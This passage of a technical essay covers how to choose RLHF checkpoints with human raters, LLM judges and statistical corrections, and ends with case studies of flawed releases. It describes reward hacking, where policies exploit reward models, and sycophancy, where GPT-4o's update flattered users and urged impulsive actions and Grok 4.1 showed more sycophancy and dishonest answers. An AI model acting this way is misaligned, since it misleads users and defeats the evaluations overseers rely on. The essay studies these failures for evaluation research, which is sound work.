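Choosing which prompts to rate is less promising. Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread across all kinds of prompts, no way of allocating the ratings does substantially better than proportional sampling. If the difference is concentrated in a few kinds, a small screening round can find them, but the win rate on those prompts no longer reflects ordinary use. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) needed 32.5% fewer annotations by choosing items carefully, but its aim was to estimate how well a judge agrees with people. *Augmenting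 Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) instead reduces the number of human reviews by using the judge's scores alongside them.

### Choosing among ten checkpoints

The sample sizes given so far are those needed to prove that one checkpoint beats another. Choosing one checkpoint out of ten is easier, because those near the peak of the quality curve are almost equally good.

Take the hypothetical run from earlier, with a save every 100 steps and the peak at step 400. Suppose the best checkpoint wins 65% of comparisons with the starting model, and that each checkpoint's lead over 50% is proportional to its gold gain. The true win rates are then:

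| Step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 58.9 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 56.4 | 53.1 |

With 300 comparisons per checkpoint, each measured win rate has a standard error of about 2.8 points, much more than the gap between steps 400 and 500. Showing that step 400 is better, with 80% power, would take about 190,000 comparisons for each. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, picking the highest measured win rate gives these results:

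| Comparisons per checkpoint | Picks step 400 | Picks step 300, 400 or 500 | Average regret (points) | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 62% | 1.3 | 9% |
| 300 | 29% | 75% | 0.8 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 88% | 0.5 | 3% |

The panel of 300 fails to pick the best checkpoint 71% of the time, but its picks lose only 5% of the gain on average. Picking at random would lose 27%, and taking the last checkpoint would lose 79%. Even 100 comparisons per checkpoint are enough to get most of the benefit. The results would be worse if the raters were biased or the curve had a sharper peak.

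The chosen checkpoint's score overstates its true win rate on average, because the highest of ten noisy scores is probably high partly by luck. With 300 comparisons per checkpoint, its measured win rate averages 67.5%, but its true win rate averages 64.2%. The final evaluation therefore needs fresh prompts.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of speech systems for Indian languages, also found that 100 to 200 raters produced a ranking close to the final one but left small score differences between neighbouring systems uncertain.

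Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can also reduce noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 programming tasks. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. In the ten-checkpoint example, averaging each score with its two neighbours would reduce the noise by about 40% and leave the true peak at step 400. This works only if quality changes smoothly from one checkpoint to the next. If neighbouring checkpoints really differ drastically, as Nguyen and colleagues report, averaging hides differences the developer wants to find.

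### Prompts, sampled responses and training seeds

Repeating an evaluation can give a different result because the prompts are different or because the checkpoints generate different responses to the same prompts. Repeating the training run adds another source of variation, since a different random seed produces different checkpoints.

Miller's sample-size formula separates the first two. For 80% power it is

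n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the difference in average score to detect, and ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the checkpoints. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances in each checkpoint's scores across responses to the same prompt, and K is the number of responses each checkpoint writes per prompt. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the σ_A² and σ_B² terms but leaves ω² unchanged.

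In one of Miller's examples, an evaluation has 198 questions graded pass/fail. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Miller uses ω² = 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which makes the figures about 12.9 and 6.8.) Extra answers are worth sampling when an automatic evaluator is inexpensive, but human raters have to rate each one.

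Wang found that variation between responses usually exceeded variation between questions once the models were paired. Wang's data all came from tests with correct answers, so the balance may differ for open-ended preferences. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes responses less random, isn't a good substitute for more samples. Miller shows that a lower temperature can increase the variance between questions, and it also tests the checkpoint under conditions that users won't experience.

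Many researchers calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap over prompts. They resample the prompts with replacement thousands of times, recompute the result each time and take the middle 95% of those results. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, one difference in human ratings was −6.5 points over 398 prompts, with an interval from −11.1 to −2.0. On a subset of 18 prompts, the difference was similar at −5.6, but the interval ran from −33.3 to +22.2.

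This bootstrap redraws only the prompts. Each prompt is redrawn with its sampled responses, so the interval reflects some response noise, but it can't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the prompts and how much from the responses. The interval also excludes variation between training seeds, because every redraw uses the same trained models.

A developer choosing which saved checkpoint to release doesn't need to know what another training seed would have produced, but one who wants to stop all future runs at step 400 does. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found that, on one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than chance would predict. A significant difference between two checkpoints can therefore be real without showing that one training step or method is generally better.

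Testing a general rule, such as stopping at step 400, requires several training runs. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses three seeds for each training environment and selects checkpoints from each run separately. If the benefit of stopping at step 400 has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the 95% interval for its average is about ±5 points with three seeds and ±1.7 with eight, even if the developer measures every checkpoint perfectly.

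## What does each evaluator cost, and how can they be combined?

At late-2026 prices, a leading LLM judge can score 20 checkpoints on 500 prompts for a few hundred dollars, while human raters might cost tens of thousands. A developer can therefore have a judge score every checkpoint and pay people to compare only a few. The developer can also use human ratings to measure and correct the judge's bias, but when checkpoints are close, the judge's scores usually replace less than half of the human ratings.

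### Prices

Scoring 20 checkpoints on 500 prompts takes 10,000 judgements. The estimates below assume each LLM judgement uses 1,500 input tokens (the instructions, the prompt and one response) and 300 output tokens.

| Evaluator | Cost per judgement | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward model, 8 billion parameters | under $0.0001 | under $1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0003 | $3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.003 | $30 |
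| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.024 | $240 |
| Crowdworkers | $5 | $50,000 |
| Medical specialists, five minutes each | $42 | $417,000 |

OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic charges $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 and $40 for the most expensive Anthropic model considered here. Both companies offer discounts for slower service. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists batch rates at half the standard rates, and OpenAI takes 30% to 40% off background requests for several models, including GPT-6 Luna.

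The reward model's figure is a rough estimate that assumes a GPU costs $3 an hour. A model of that size needs about 16 billion operations per token, so one GPU could process 10 million tokens in about 15 minutes. The estimate excludes the reward model's main cost, which is the comparisons the developer holds back to train it.

The crowdworker price of $5 per judgement is an illustrative figure from *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026). Short comparisons can cost much less. If a rater earns $20 an hour and takes three minutes per comparison, each judgement costs $1, and 10,000 judgements cost $10,000. Unell and colleagues cite rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would cost $5 million if each took an hour, as in *GDPval*.

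The LLM judge's cost also depends on how the developer uses it. With Fable 5.2, comparing each response with a reference in both orders raises the cost from $240 to about $560. Having the judge reason for 2,000 tokens before each pointwise score would add $800.

Price differences between judges matter more for training than for checkpoint selection. In Yang and colleagues' rubric experiments, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge per input token and 25 times as much per output token. They could afford to use the training judge for every response at every step, but the stronger judge only for periodic evaluation. Choosing Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Luna in the table costs an extra $237, which would pay for only 47 human ratings at $5 each. The savings from using the cheapest judge may also not be worthwhile. GPT-6 Luna was the weakest of five judges in Han and Kim's comparison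 with human voters, while Haiku 4.5 was one of the two best.

### When is a biased judge worth more than a panel?

A judge that sees unlimited prompts has no sampling noise left, so the error in its win rate equals its bias, b. An unbiased panel that rates n prompts has a standard error of about 0.5/√n when the checkpoints are close. The two errors are the same size when

n = 0.25 / b²

| Judge's bias (points) | Equivalent human comparisons | Cost at $5 each |
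|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | $12,500 |
| 2 | 625 | $3,125 |
| 3 | 278 | $1,390 |
| 5 | 100 | $500 |
| 10 | 25 | $125 |

A judge with a bias of 3 points is therefore more accurate than a panel of 100 ratings and less accurate than a panel of 500. In practice the judge also scores a limited number of prompts. With bias b and m prompts, it is as accurate as 0.25/(b² + 0.25/m) human comparisons, which is about 179 for a 3-point bias (b = 0.03) and 500 prompts.

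The bias here is the error in the win rate between the two checkpoints, so b is zero if the judge overrates both equally.

A judge can be riskier than a human panel with the same error, because a judge that shares some of the training reward's mistakes will usually err in favour of the later checkpoint. The comparison also assumes that the panel is unbiased. If training has made wrong answers more persuasive, extra ratings may not make the panel more accurate than the judge.

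A developer rarely knows b in advance. Measuring it requires human ratings of the same responses, and the developer can also use those ratings to correct the judge's win rate.

### Correcting the judge with a few human ratings

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many automatic judgements with a small number of human ones. Suppose a developer wants to compare a late checkpoint with an earlier one:

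1. The judge compares their responses to 5,000 prompts and prefers the late checkpoint on 58%.
2. The developer picks 400 of those prompts at random, and people compare the same responses. They prefer the late checkpoint on 204 prompts, or 51%.
3. On those 400 prompts, the judge preferred the late checkpoint 228 times, or 57%. It therefore overrated the late checkpoint by 6 points.
4. Subtracting 6 points from 58% gives a corrected win rate of 52%.

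The corrected result has a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points, so the late checkpoint may not be better. The judge's uncorrected result looked conclusive because its interval was only about ±1.4 points.

The corrected figure is only slightly more precise than the human ratings alone, which have an interval of ±4.9. The correction is noisy because the judge and the raters disagreed on 80 of the 400 prompts. If they had disagreed on more than about a quarter of the prompts, the corrected figure would be less precise than the human ratings alone.

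A small change avoids that problem:

corrected win rate = human average on the subset + λ × (judge's average on all prompts − judge's average on the subset)

Setting λ to 1 gives the procedure above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When human and judge verdicts vary by similar amounts, the best λ is close to ρ, the correlation between them. In the example, ρ is 0.60 and the best λ is 0.61, so the estimate is 51 + 0.61 × (58 − 57) = 51.6%, with an interval of ±4.0. This is as precise as an estimate from about 600 human ratings alone, but it uses only 400. At $5 per rating, using the judge saves $1,000 on human ratings, and running its 5,000 comparisons in both orders costs about $280 with Fable 5.2.

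With n human ratings and N judged prompts, the variance is

σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

where σ² is the variance of a single human rating, about 0.25 for a close comparison. If N is very large, the share of human ratings saved is ρ². For two-way verdicts that split about evenly, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the judge's agreement with a human rater:

| Judge–human agreement | Correlation (ρ) | Human ratings saved |
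|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 16% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 36% |
| 85% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 64% |

The 72% agreement that two studies of fairly close responses found would save only about 19%.

The correction applies only to the pair of checkpoints it was measured on. If the judge's bias grows during training, a correction measured at step 300 will be too small at step 700, so developers need human ratings for every pair they compare.

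### How much can a judge save?

Human disagreement limits the savings even if the judge is perfect. When raters often disagree about a pair of responses, no judge can reliably predict which one a given rater will prefer. For a close comparison, ρ² can't exceed 2a − 1, where a is now the agreement between two human raters. A perfect judge could save 44% of the ratings at the 72% agreement in OpenAI's summarisation project, but only 30% at 65%, the figure for pairs of summaries from a single policy.

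*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves another limit, on measuring how often a model is correct. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

An example with two-option questions shows where the half comes from. Suppose the policy and the judge each answer 90% of the questions correctly, and they make their mistakes on different questions. The judge rejects an answer whenever it disagrees with it. It therefore rejects the 10% of answers that are wrong and another 10% that are right, so half of its rejections are false alarms. If e is the error rate of both models, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is

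ρ² = (1 − 2e) / (2 − 2e)

At e = 0.10 this is 0.44, so the judge saves 44% of the labels. As both models approach perfect accuracy, the saving approaches one half but never reaches it. If the judge and the policy made mistakes independently, the saving in this example would fall to 39%, because the judge would accept some of the policy's wrong answers.

The theorem matters to a laboratory training its best model, because a stronger judge may not be available. It doesn't restrict a developer who trains a small policy and uses a much stronger judge. For judgements of taste rather than correctness, disagreement between raters is usually the more relevant limit.

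### Dividing the budget

If a human rating costs c_H and a judgement costs c_J, minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

n/N = √[(1 − ρ²)c_J / (ρ²c_H)]

With ρ = 0.6, human ratings at $5 and two-order comparisons at $0.056, people should rate about 14% of the prompts that the judge evaluates. Because of the square root, this share is fairly insensitive to prices. It would only halve if human ratings cost four times as much.

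*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule. In its experiments, the cheap judge cost about a sixteenth as much as the gold labeller, and the optimal share of gold labels was about 17%. The experiments used only 5% but still ranked the systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. However, the gold labels came from GPT-5, whose verdicts may be easier for another language model to predict than people's.

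The paper also gives a version of the rule for cases where the judge is calibrated once and the result is applied to several policies. Sharing the calibration makes each gold label more valuable, so the best share of gold labels rises. Sharing is risky for checkpoints because it assumes that the judge's relation to the gold labels stays the same throughout training.

As an alternative to uniform random sampling, *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) sends an item to the expensive rater only when the answer is likely to be worth the cost. To keep the estimate unbiased, items with a lower chance of selection need more weight. If a pair has a 20% chance of going to a person, the difference between the human and judge verdicts counts five times. Without this weighting, a developer who sends people only the judge's hardest cases would measure the judge's bias on unrepresentative prompts.

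Other methods divide a budget among several automatic judges. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines predictors of different prices with a set of fully labelled examples, and relies more on the expensive predictors as the budget grows. It gave lower error than existing methods for the same budget, including on data from Chatbot Arena. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) takes judges of known cost and estimates how noisy each one is on each prompt, since a small specialised judge can be more reliable than a large general one in some fields. But a judge with low noise can still be biased, for example if it consistently prefers the late checkpoint. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* likewise concentrates repeated queries on the prompts where one judge's scores vary most, but this doesn't replace human labels.

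If the aim is only to check whether a judge agrees with people, the method of Unell and colleagues can make a small sample more informative. It draws 20 random subsets of the prompts and measures how well the judge agrees with other language models on each. People then rate the subset where this agreement is closest to the agreement on all the prompts. In a medical example, this saved $1,041.67, about the price of 25 five-minute ratings at $500 an hour. The method reduces noise but adds some bias, so it suits a preliminary check of the judge better than the final comparison of checkpoints.

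### Shortlisting before human rating

The corrections above help with one comparison. To choose among 20 checkpoints, the developer can save much more by not asking people about most of them:

1. Have an LLM judge score every checkpoint on the same 500 prompts. The judge should be strong and as unrelated to the training reward as possible.
2. Shortlist the judge's favourite and two earlier checkpoints, spaced well apart.
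3. Have people compare the favourite with the nearer of the two, and that one with the earliest, on about 300 prompts per pair. If they prefer the earliest finalist, add a still earlier checkpoint and compare again.
4. Compare the winner with a safe alternative, such as the model already in use, on about 300 new prompts.

With Fable 5.2 as the judge and $5 ratings, this costs $240 + $3,000 + $1,500 = $4,740. Human ratings of every checkpoint on every prompt would cost $50,000.

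The shortlist should reach backwards because a judge's favourite is more likely to be too late than too early. Take the hypothetical ten-checkpoint run from the previous section, whose best checkpoint is at step 400, and suppose the judge's bias grows by 2 points every 100 steps:

| Step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate (%) | 58.9 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 56.4 | 53.1 |
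| Judge's win rate (%) | 60.9 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 73.1 |

The judge ranks step 700 highest, but that checkpoint is 3.4 points below the best one, a shortfall equal to 23% of the gain from training. The judge's top three checkpoints are steps 700, 600 and 800, and even a panel that always chose the best of these would end up 1.6 points below the best checkpoint. A shortlist of steps 700, 500 and 300 contains two checkpoints within half a point of the best.

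Human raters need to detect that step 500 is better than step 700, but they don't need to separate steps 300 and 500, which are almost equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, step 500 beats step 700 in 53.2% of direct comparisons. With 300 ratings, an unbiased panel would prefer step 500 about 87% of the time. Adding the judge's verdicts on several thousand prompts, with the correction described above, would raise that probability somewhat.

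The last step needs new prompts because luck has probably inflated the winning checkpoint's score on the old ones. This step may also show that no checkpoint from the run is worth using.

### When to score and when to stop

Scoring one checkpoint on 500 prompts with Fable 5.2 costs about $12, so the developer can afford to score every saved checkpoint during the run. The developer may then also be able to use the scores to decide when to stop training, which saves computing time. Stopping early requires a better evaluator than choosing a checkpoint at the end, because the developer has to recognise the peak soon after it has passed, without seeing the whole curve.

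*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a stopping rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared GPUs. The rule stops a run when its evaluation score has fallen twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. In the paper's simulator, 60% of the RLHF runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then got worse, while the other 40% kept improving. The scheduler had each run's scores but not its type.

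With scores at every 15% of a run, the rule caught 99.3% of the runs that were getting worse (its recall) and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of the runs it stopped, 98.3% were getting worse (its precision). Stopping every RLHF run at a fixed point, regardless of its scores, saved more computing time but cut short 64.5% of the healthy runs. Watching for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of the bad runs, because in the simulator the loss levels off in both good and bad runs.

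The rule saved more computing time when scoring was more frequent. It saved 24% of the planned time with scores at every 5% of a run, 10% at the usual interval and less than 1% with scores at every 30%. Requiring more declines made the rule less useful, because it stopped fewer jobs. It stopped 93 of 200 jobs after two declines, 57 after three and only 2 after four, since few runs had four scores left after their peak.

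These results depend heavily on the simulated curves, which have clear peaks or keep rising. Real curves can stay nearly flat for a long time. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent noise, there is a 77% chance that the scores will fall twice in a row somewhere in the sequence. With 20 checkpoints, the chance is 97%. More frequent scoring therefore makes false alarms more likely. The paper's test of scoring frequency reports the computing time saved but not the rate of false alarms.

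Zhang and colleagues tested the rule with noisier scores. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, precision fell to 91% and recall to 89%. At 0.12, precision fell to 81% and recall to 70%. For comparison, a win rate from 300 human comparisons has a standard error of 0.03. Zhang and colleagues recommend replaying real training records as the next test, and warn that errors correlated from one checkpoint to the next could cause more false alarms.

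The simulator also models the evaluation score as true quality plus noise. If a judge shares the training reward's mistakes, its scores may never fall, even if true quality does, and the rule would then let the run continue to the end.

A more cautious developer could stop the run only if the current checkpoint scores more than two standard errors below the best earlier one, on the same prompts, at two evaluations in a row. Pausing the run instead of ending it would also help, because the developer could resume training if human raters disagreed with the judge.

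### Signals that need no evaluator

Some signals come from the policy or the training records and require no outside grader. One is the grader-free rubric check described earlier, which Mahmoud and colleagues call the *self-internalization gap*. They compute it from ten responses to each of 300 prompts, which the policy writes with the rubric in view:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

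The gap is normally negative. A value of −0.30 means a typical token is about 26% less likely without the rubric, since e^(−0.30) is 0.74. The gap moves towards zero as the policy absorbs the rubric.

In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. But any two measures that improve through most of a run will be highly correlated. The two runs with the weaker grader provide better evidence, because the gap stopped improving around the middle, as the panel's score did. Even there, the two peaks were only within 100 steps of each other, which is a loose match in a run of about 450 steps.

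The gap also saves less money than one might expect, because it takes 3,000 fresh responses per checkpoint, or 60,000 for 20 checkpoints, compared with 10,000 for the judge in the price table. Three judges grading 300 responses would cost about $83 per checkpoint at Fable 5.2's price, even if each verdict ran to 2,000 tokens. The gap is most useful when a developer can't send responses to an outside model, or suspects that all the available judges share an error.

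Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual responses instead. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers. Training encourages it to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. They describe the starting model's responses by the mean μ and covariance Σ of these numbers, then measure how far a later response, s, lies from them:

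D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between the numbers. If the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, about 1% of them should lie beyond a known threshold. The warning signal is the share of the trained policy's responses beyond that threshold.

In runs with an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently far from the starting model's responses. GPT-4 looked for known symptoms such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so the test provides little evidence about subtler failures such as persuasive errors.

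The measure also requires an InfoRM reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. Like KL distance, it measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change is an improvement. A sharp rise is a good reason to inspect the responses, but the best checkpoint may come well before the rise, or after it if the policy has learned something new and useful.

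The cheapest signal comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who average the training reward over the few per cent of prompts where the policy was most uncertain in the steps just before each checkpoint. They measure uncertainty by the average negative log-probability per token. They reason that success on hard problems indicates general ability better than success on easy ones, which most checkpoints can solve.

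The method uses only data already in the training records, but the sample is small. In the main experiments, the 100 steps before a checkpoint contain 800 prompts, so the hardest 3% would be 24 prompts with eight answers each. For the models trained on grade-school problems, most differences between this selection rule and the others were within the variation between three training seeds. On a set of competition problems, one model scored 20.2% with this rule and 18.2% with validation reward, while another scored 20.3% with this rule and 21.5% with validation reward. A developer with a reliable correctness check could use the method to break ties between checkpoints without collecting more data. With a learned reward, the reward model may be least reliable on the prompts where the policy is most uncertain.

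## What have developers done when the scores disagreed?

In the two best-documented failures, developers released a model because it did well on a well-measured score, even though another check had raised doubts. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 after users in a trial liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt something was off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In late 2024, Meta released a chatbot that its reward model strongly preferred on one set of prompts but rejected on another, and users engaged with it less deeply than with its predecessor. In both cases, the favourable score came from much the same kind of data as the training reward.

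In most published cases, developers chose between finished candidates rather than checkpoints of one run. They used much the same evaluators, however, and had much the same problem deciding which one to trust.

### Llama 2

Meta used all three kinds of evaluator to develop its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive RLHF versions, developed as Meta collected new human comparisons and improved its reward models. Meta trained several variants of each version and chose among them by the score from its latest reward model, which saved time and money. People evaluated only the major versions.

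The researchers checked the reward model in two ways. Three annotators rated answers to a set of test prompts on a seven-point scale, and the reward scores generally matched their ratings well. They also used a second, more general reward model, trained on public preference data, in case the first had drifted away from human preferences. The researchers had not yet seen the two diverge, and suggested that regular updates might be preventing it. But the main reward models were also trained partly on public preference data, so they may have shared some errors with the second model.

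All the evaluators favoured Llama 2 over ChatGPT, but the automatic ones suggested a much clearer win than human raters did. Meta's own reward model gave the latest version a bigger lead than GPT-4 did, though GPT-4 still preferred it more than 60% of the time. Human raters, working with a different set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model on 36% and called 31.5% ties, which gives a win rate of about 52% whether ties are counted as half a win or left out.

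The researchers found one regression by reading the model's output. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines, even though the models were improving overall. It had trained only on samples from the second version, and adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem. An average score can hide a loss like this. If poems make up 2% of the prompts and their scores fall by 20 points, the average falls by only 0.4 points.

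Touvron and colleagues also checked for regressions during the next round of data collection. They had both the new model and the previous one write responses, so the human comparisons they needed anyway for training showed whether the new model was better.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four checks before a release: offline evaluations on fixed datasets, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and A/B tests. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new model, and the company compares their feedback and behaviour with other users'.

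*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail about the choice, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off.

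OpenAI released HH anyway, finishing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained about its absurd flattery. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this update because they measured something close to what training had just optimised. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the A/B tests also counted. If users tend to rate flattery highly, training produces more of it and the tests then count it as an improvement. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but does not explicitly connect this to the A/B tests. It believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

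Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the tone team found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had a fairly precise warning. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test, although its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

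In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) attributes the decision to researchers' habit of trusting what they can measure. With so many measurements available, they can easily assume that nothing important is missing. Lambert adds that new models often feel strange to testers, who may struggle to say what is wrong. The decision is more understandable given that a company that held back every such model would release very few.

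OpenAI announced several changes afterwards:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
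- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but GG was one of the last couple of updates, which chief executive Sam Altman said had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Comparing each new model only with the current one can miss this kind of gradual drift, since every step may look small or even welcome. Including an older model would make the total change easier to see.

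Some users still preferred GPT-4o to its successors. When OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who found the newer model cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. The A/B test may therefore have measured some users' preferences correctly, but OpenAI was wrong to treat those preferences as a sufficient measure of quality.

### Meta's character chatbots

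*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of scores and outcomes. The team developed 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, people compared each version with the previous one. After the launch, the team relied on reward models and seven-day A/B tests.

The team used the reward model to calculate each new version's win rate over the old one, separately for prompts from ordinary users and from internal testers. The A/B tests measured *breadth*, how regularly users engaged with the chatbots, and *depth*, how much they engaged if they did at all.

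| Version | Win rate, user prompts (%) | Win rate, internal prompts (%) | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.4 | +3.5 |
| 9 | 53.6 | 59.4 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.1 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.5 | +18.2 |
| 12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.05 | −2.9 |
| 13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.1 | +19.4 |
| 14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.4 | +5.0 |

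Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts and the lowest on internal prompts. Its breadth barely changed, and its depth fell by 2.9% (95% interval about −5.6% to −0.2%). Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user traffic used to train the reward model.

The reward model's earlier results would have given developers little reason to doubt it. Excluding version 12, the other seven versions rank in almost the same order by win rate on user prompts as by breadth gain, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Including version 12 lowers the correlation to 0.45. The true relationship may be weaker than 0.93 suggests, because product changes also affected engagement. For example, image generation launched with version 9 and by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, equal to that version's entire gain.

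Changing the prompts exposed the problem, but switching to a second type of reward model did not. The second model compared both responses together instead of scoring each separately, and it picked version 12's response on 66.8% of user prompts. It had started from the same pretrained weights as the first model and was trained on the same preference data.

After this failure, the team decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They also treat an unusually high win rate or a large difference between the two prompt sets as a warning. The cap limits how far each round of training can optimize the reward, somewhat like a KL limit.

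The cap does not fit the team's own results very well, because it would have ruled out versions 11 and 14, which had the two largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the new limits, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts. The difference between prompt sets looks more useful, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Any threshold is still a guess, because the team had only one failure to learn from.

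The reward model also overestimated progress relative to the human comparisons before launch. For versions 2 to 7, it predicted win rates of 53.6% to 57.6% over the previous version, while the human comparisons gave 50.2% to 52.5%. The two sets of win rates had a rank correlation of zero across these six versions. Some difference is to be expected, because disagreement between raters pulls human win rates towards 50%, and the raters held conversations while the reward model scored responses to fixed prompts.

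Comparisons with GPT-4o show the exaggeration more clearly. People preferred version 3 to GPT-4o 37.4% of the time, and version 7 to GPT-4o 46.2% of the time. If we start from version 3's result and add up the reward model's predicted gains through version 7 under the Bradley–Terry model, we get an estimated win rate of 65% for version 7. Adding up the smaller gains from the human comparisons gives 43%, which is much closer to the measured rate.

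Each human result would have been hard to establish on its own because detecting a true win rate of 51.3% with 80% power takes about 11,600 comparisons. The paper reports no human comparisons after the launch, so we do not know whether people would have preferred version 12's responses to version 11's.

Engagement also differs from quality. The GPT-4o update brought users back more often too. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and friendly goodbyes are common. A model trained to predict those ratings may therefore reward flattery, so they used the predictions only to help select training examples, not as a reward for reinforcement learning. Version 12's A/B results are good evidence that the reward model failed to predict engagement, but weaker evidence that the responses got worse.

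### Two later releases

xAI's Grok 4.1 shows a developer releasing a model despite worse results on specific behaviour tests. The company tried preliminary builds on live traffic for two weeks in November 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), users preferred the new model to the previous one in 64.78% of blind comparisons. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy rate of 7% for Grok 4, against 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without. The rate of dishonest answers rose from 43% to 49% and 46%.

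The sycophancy test consists of factual questions that include a wrong suggestion from the user, so it measures something narrower than flattery. In the model card, xAI credits training with reducing sycophancy but does not discuss the increase since Grok 4. xAI does not explain in either document how it weighed these results against users' preferences, or whether the increase affected users after release.

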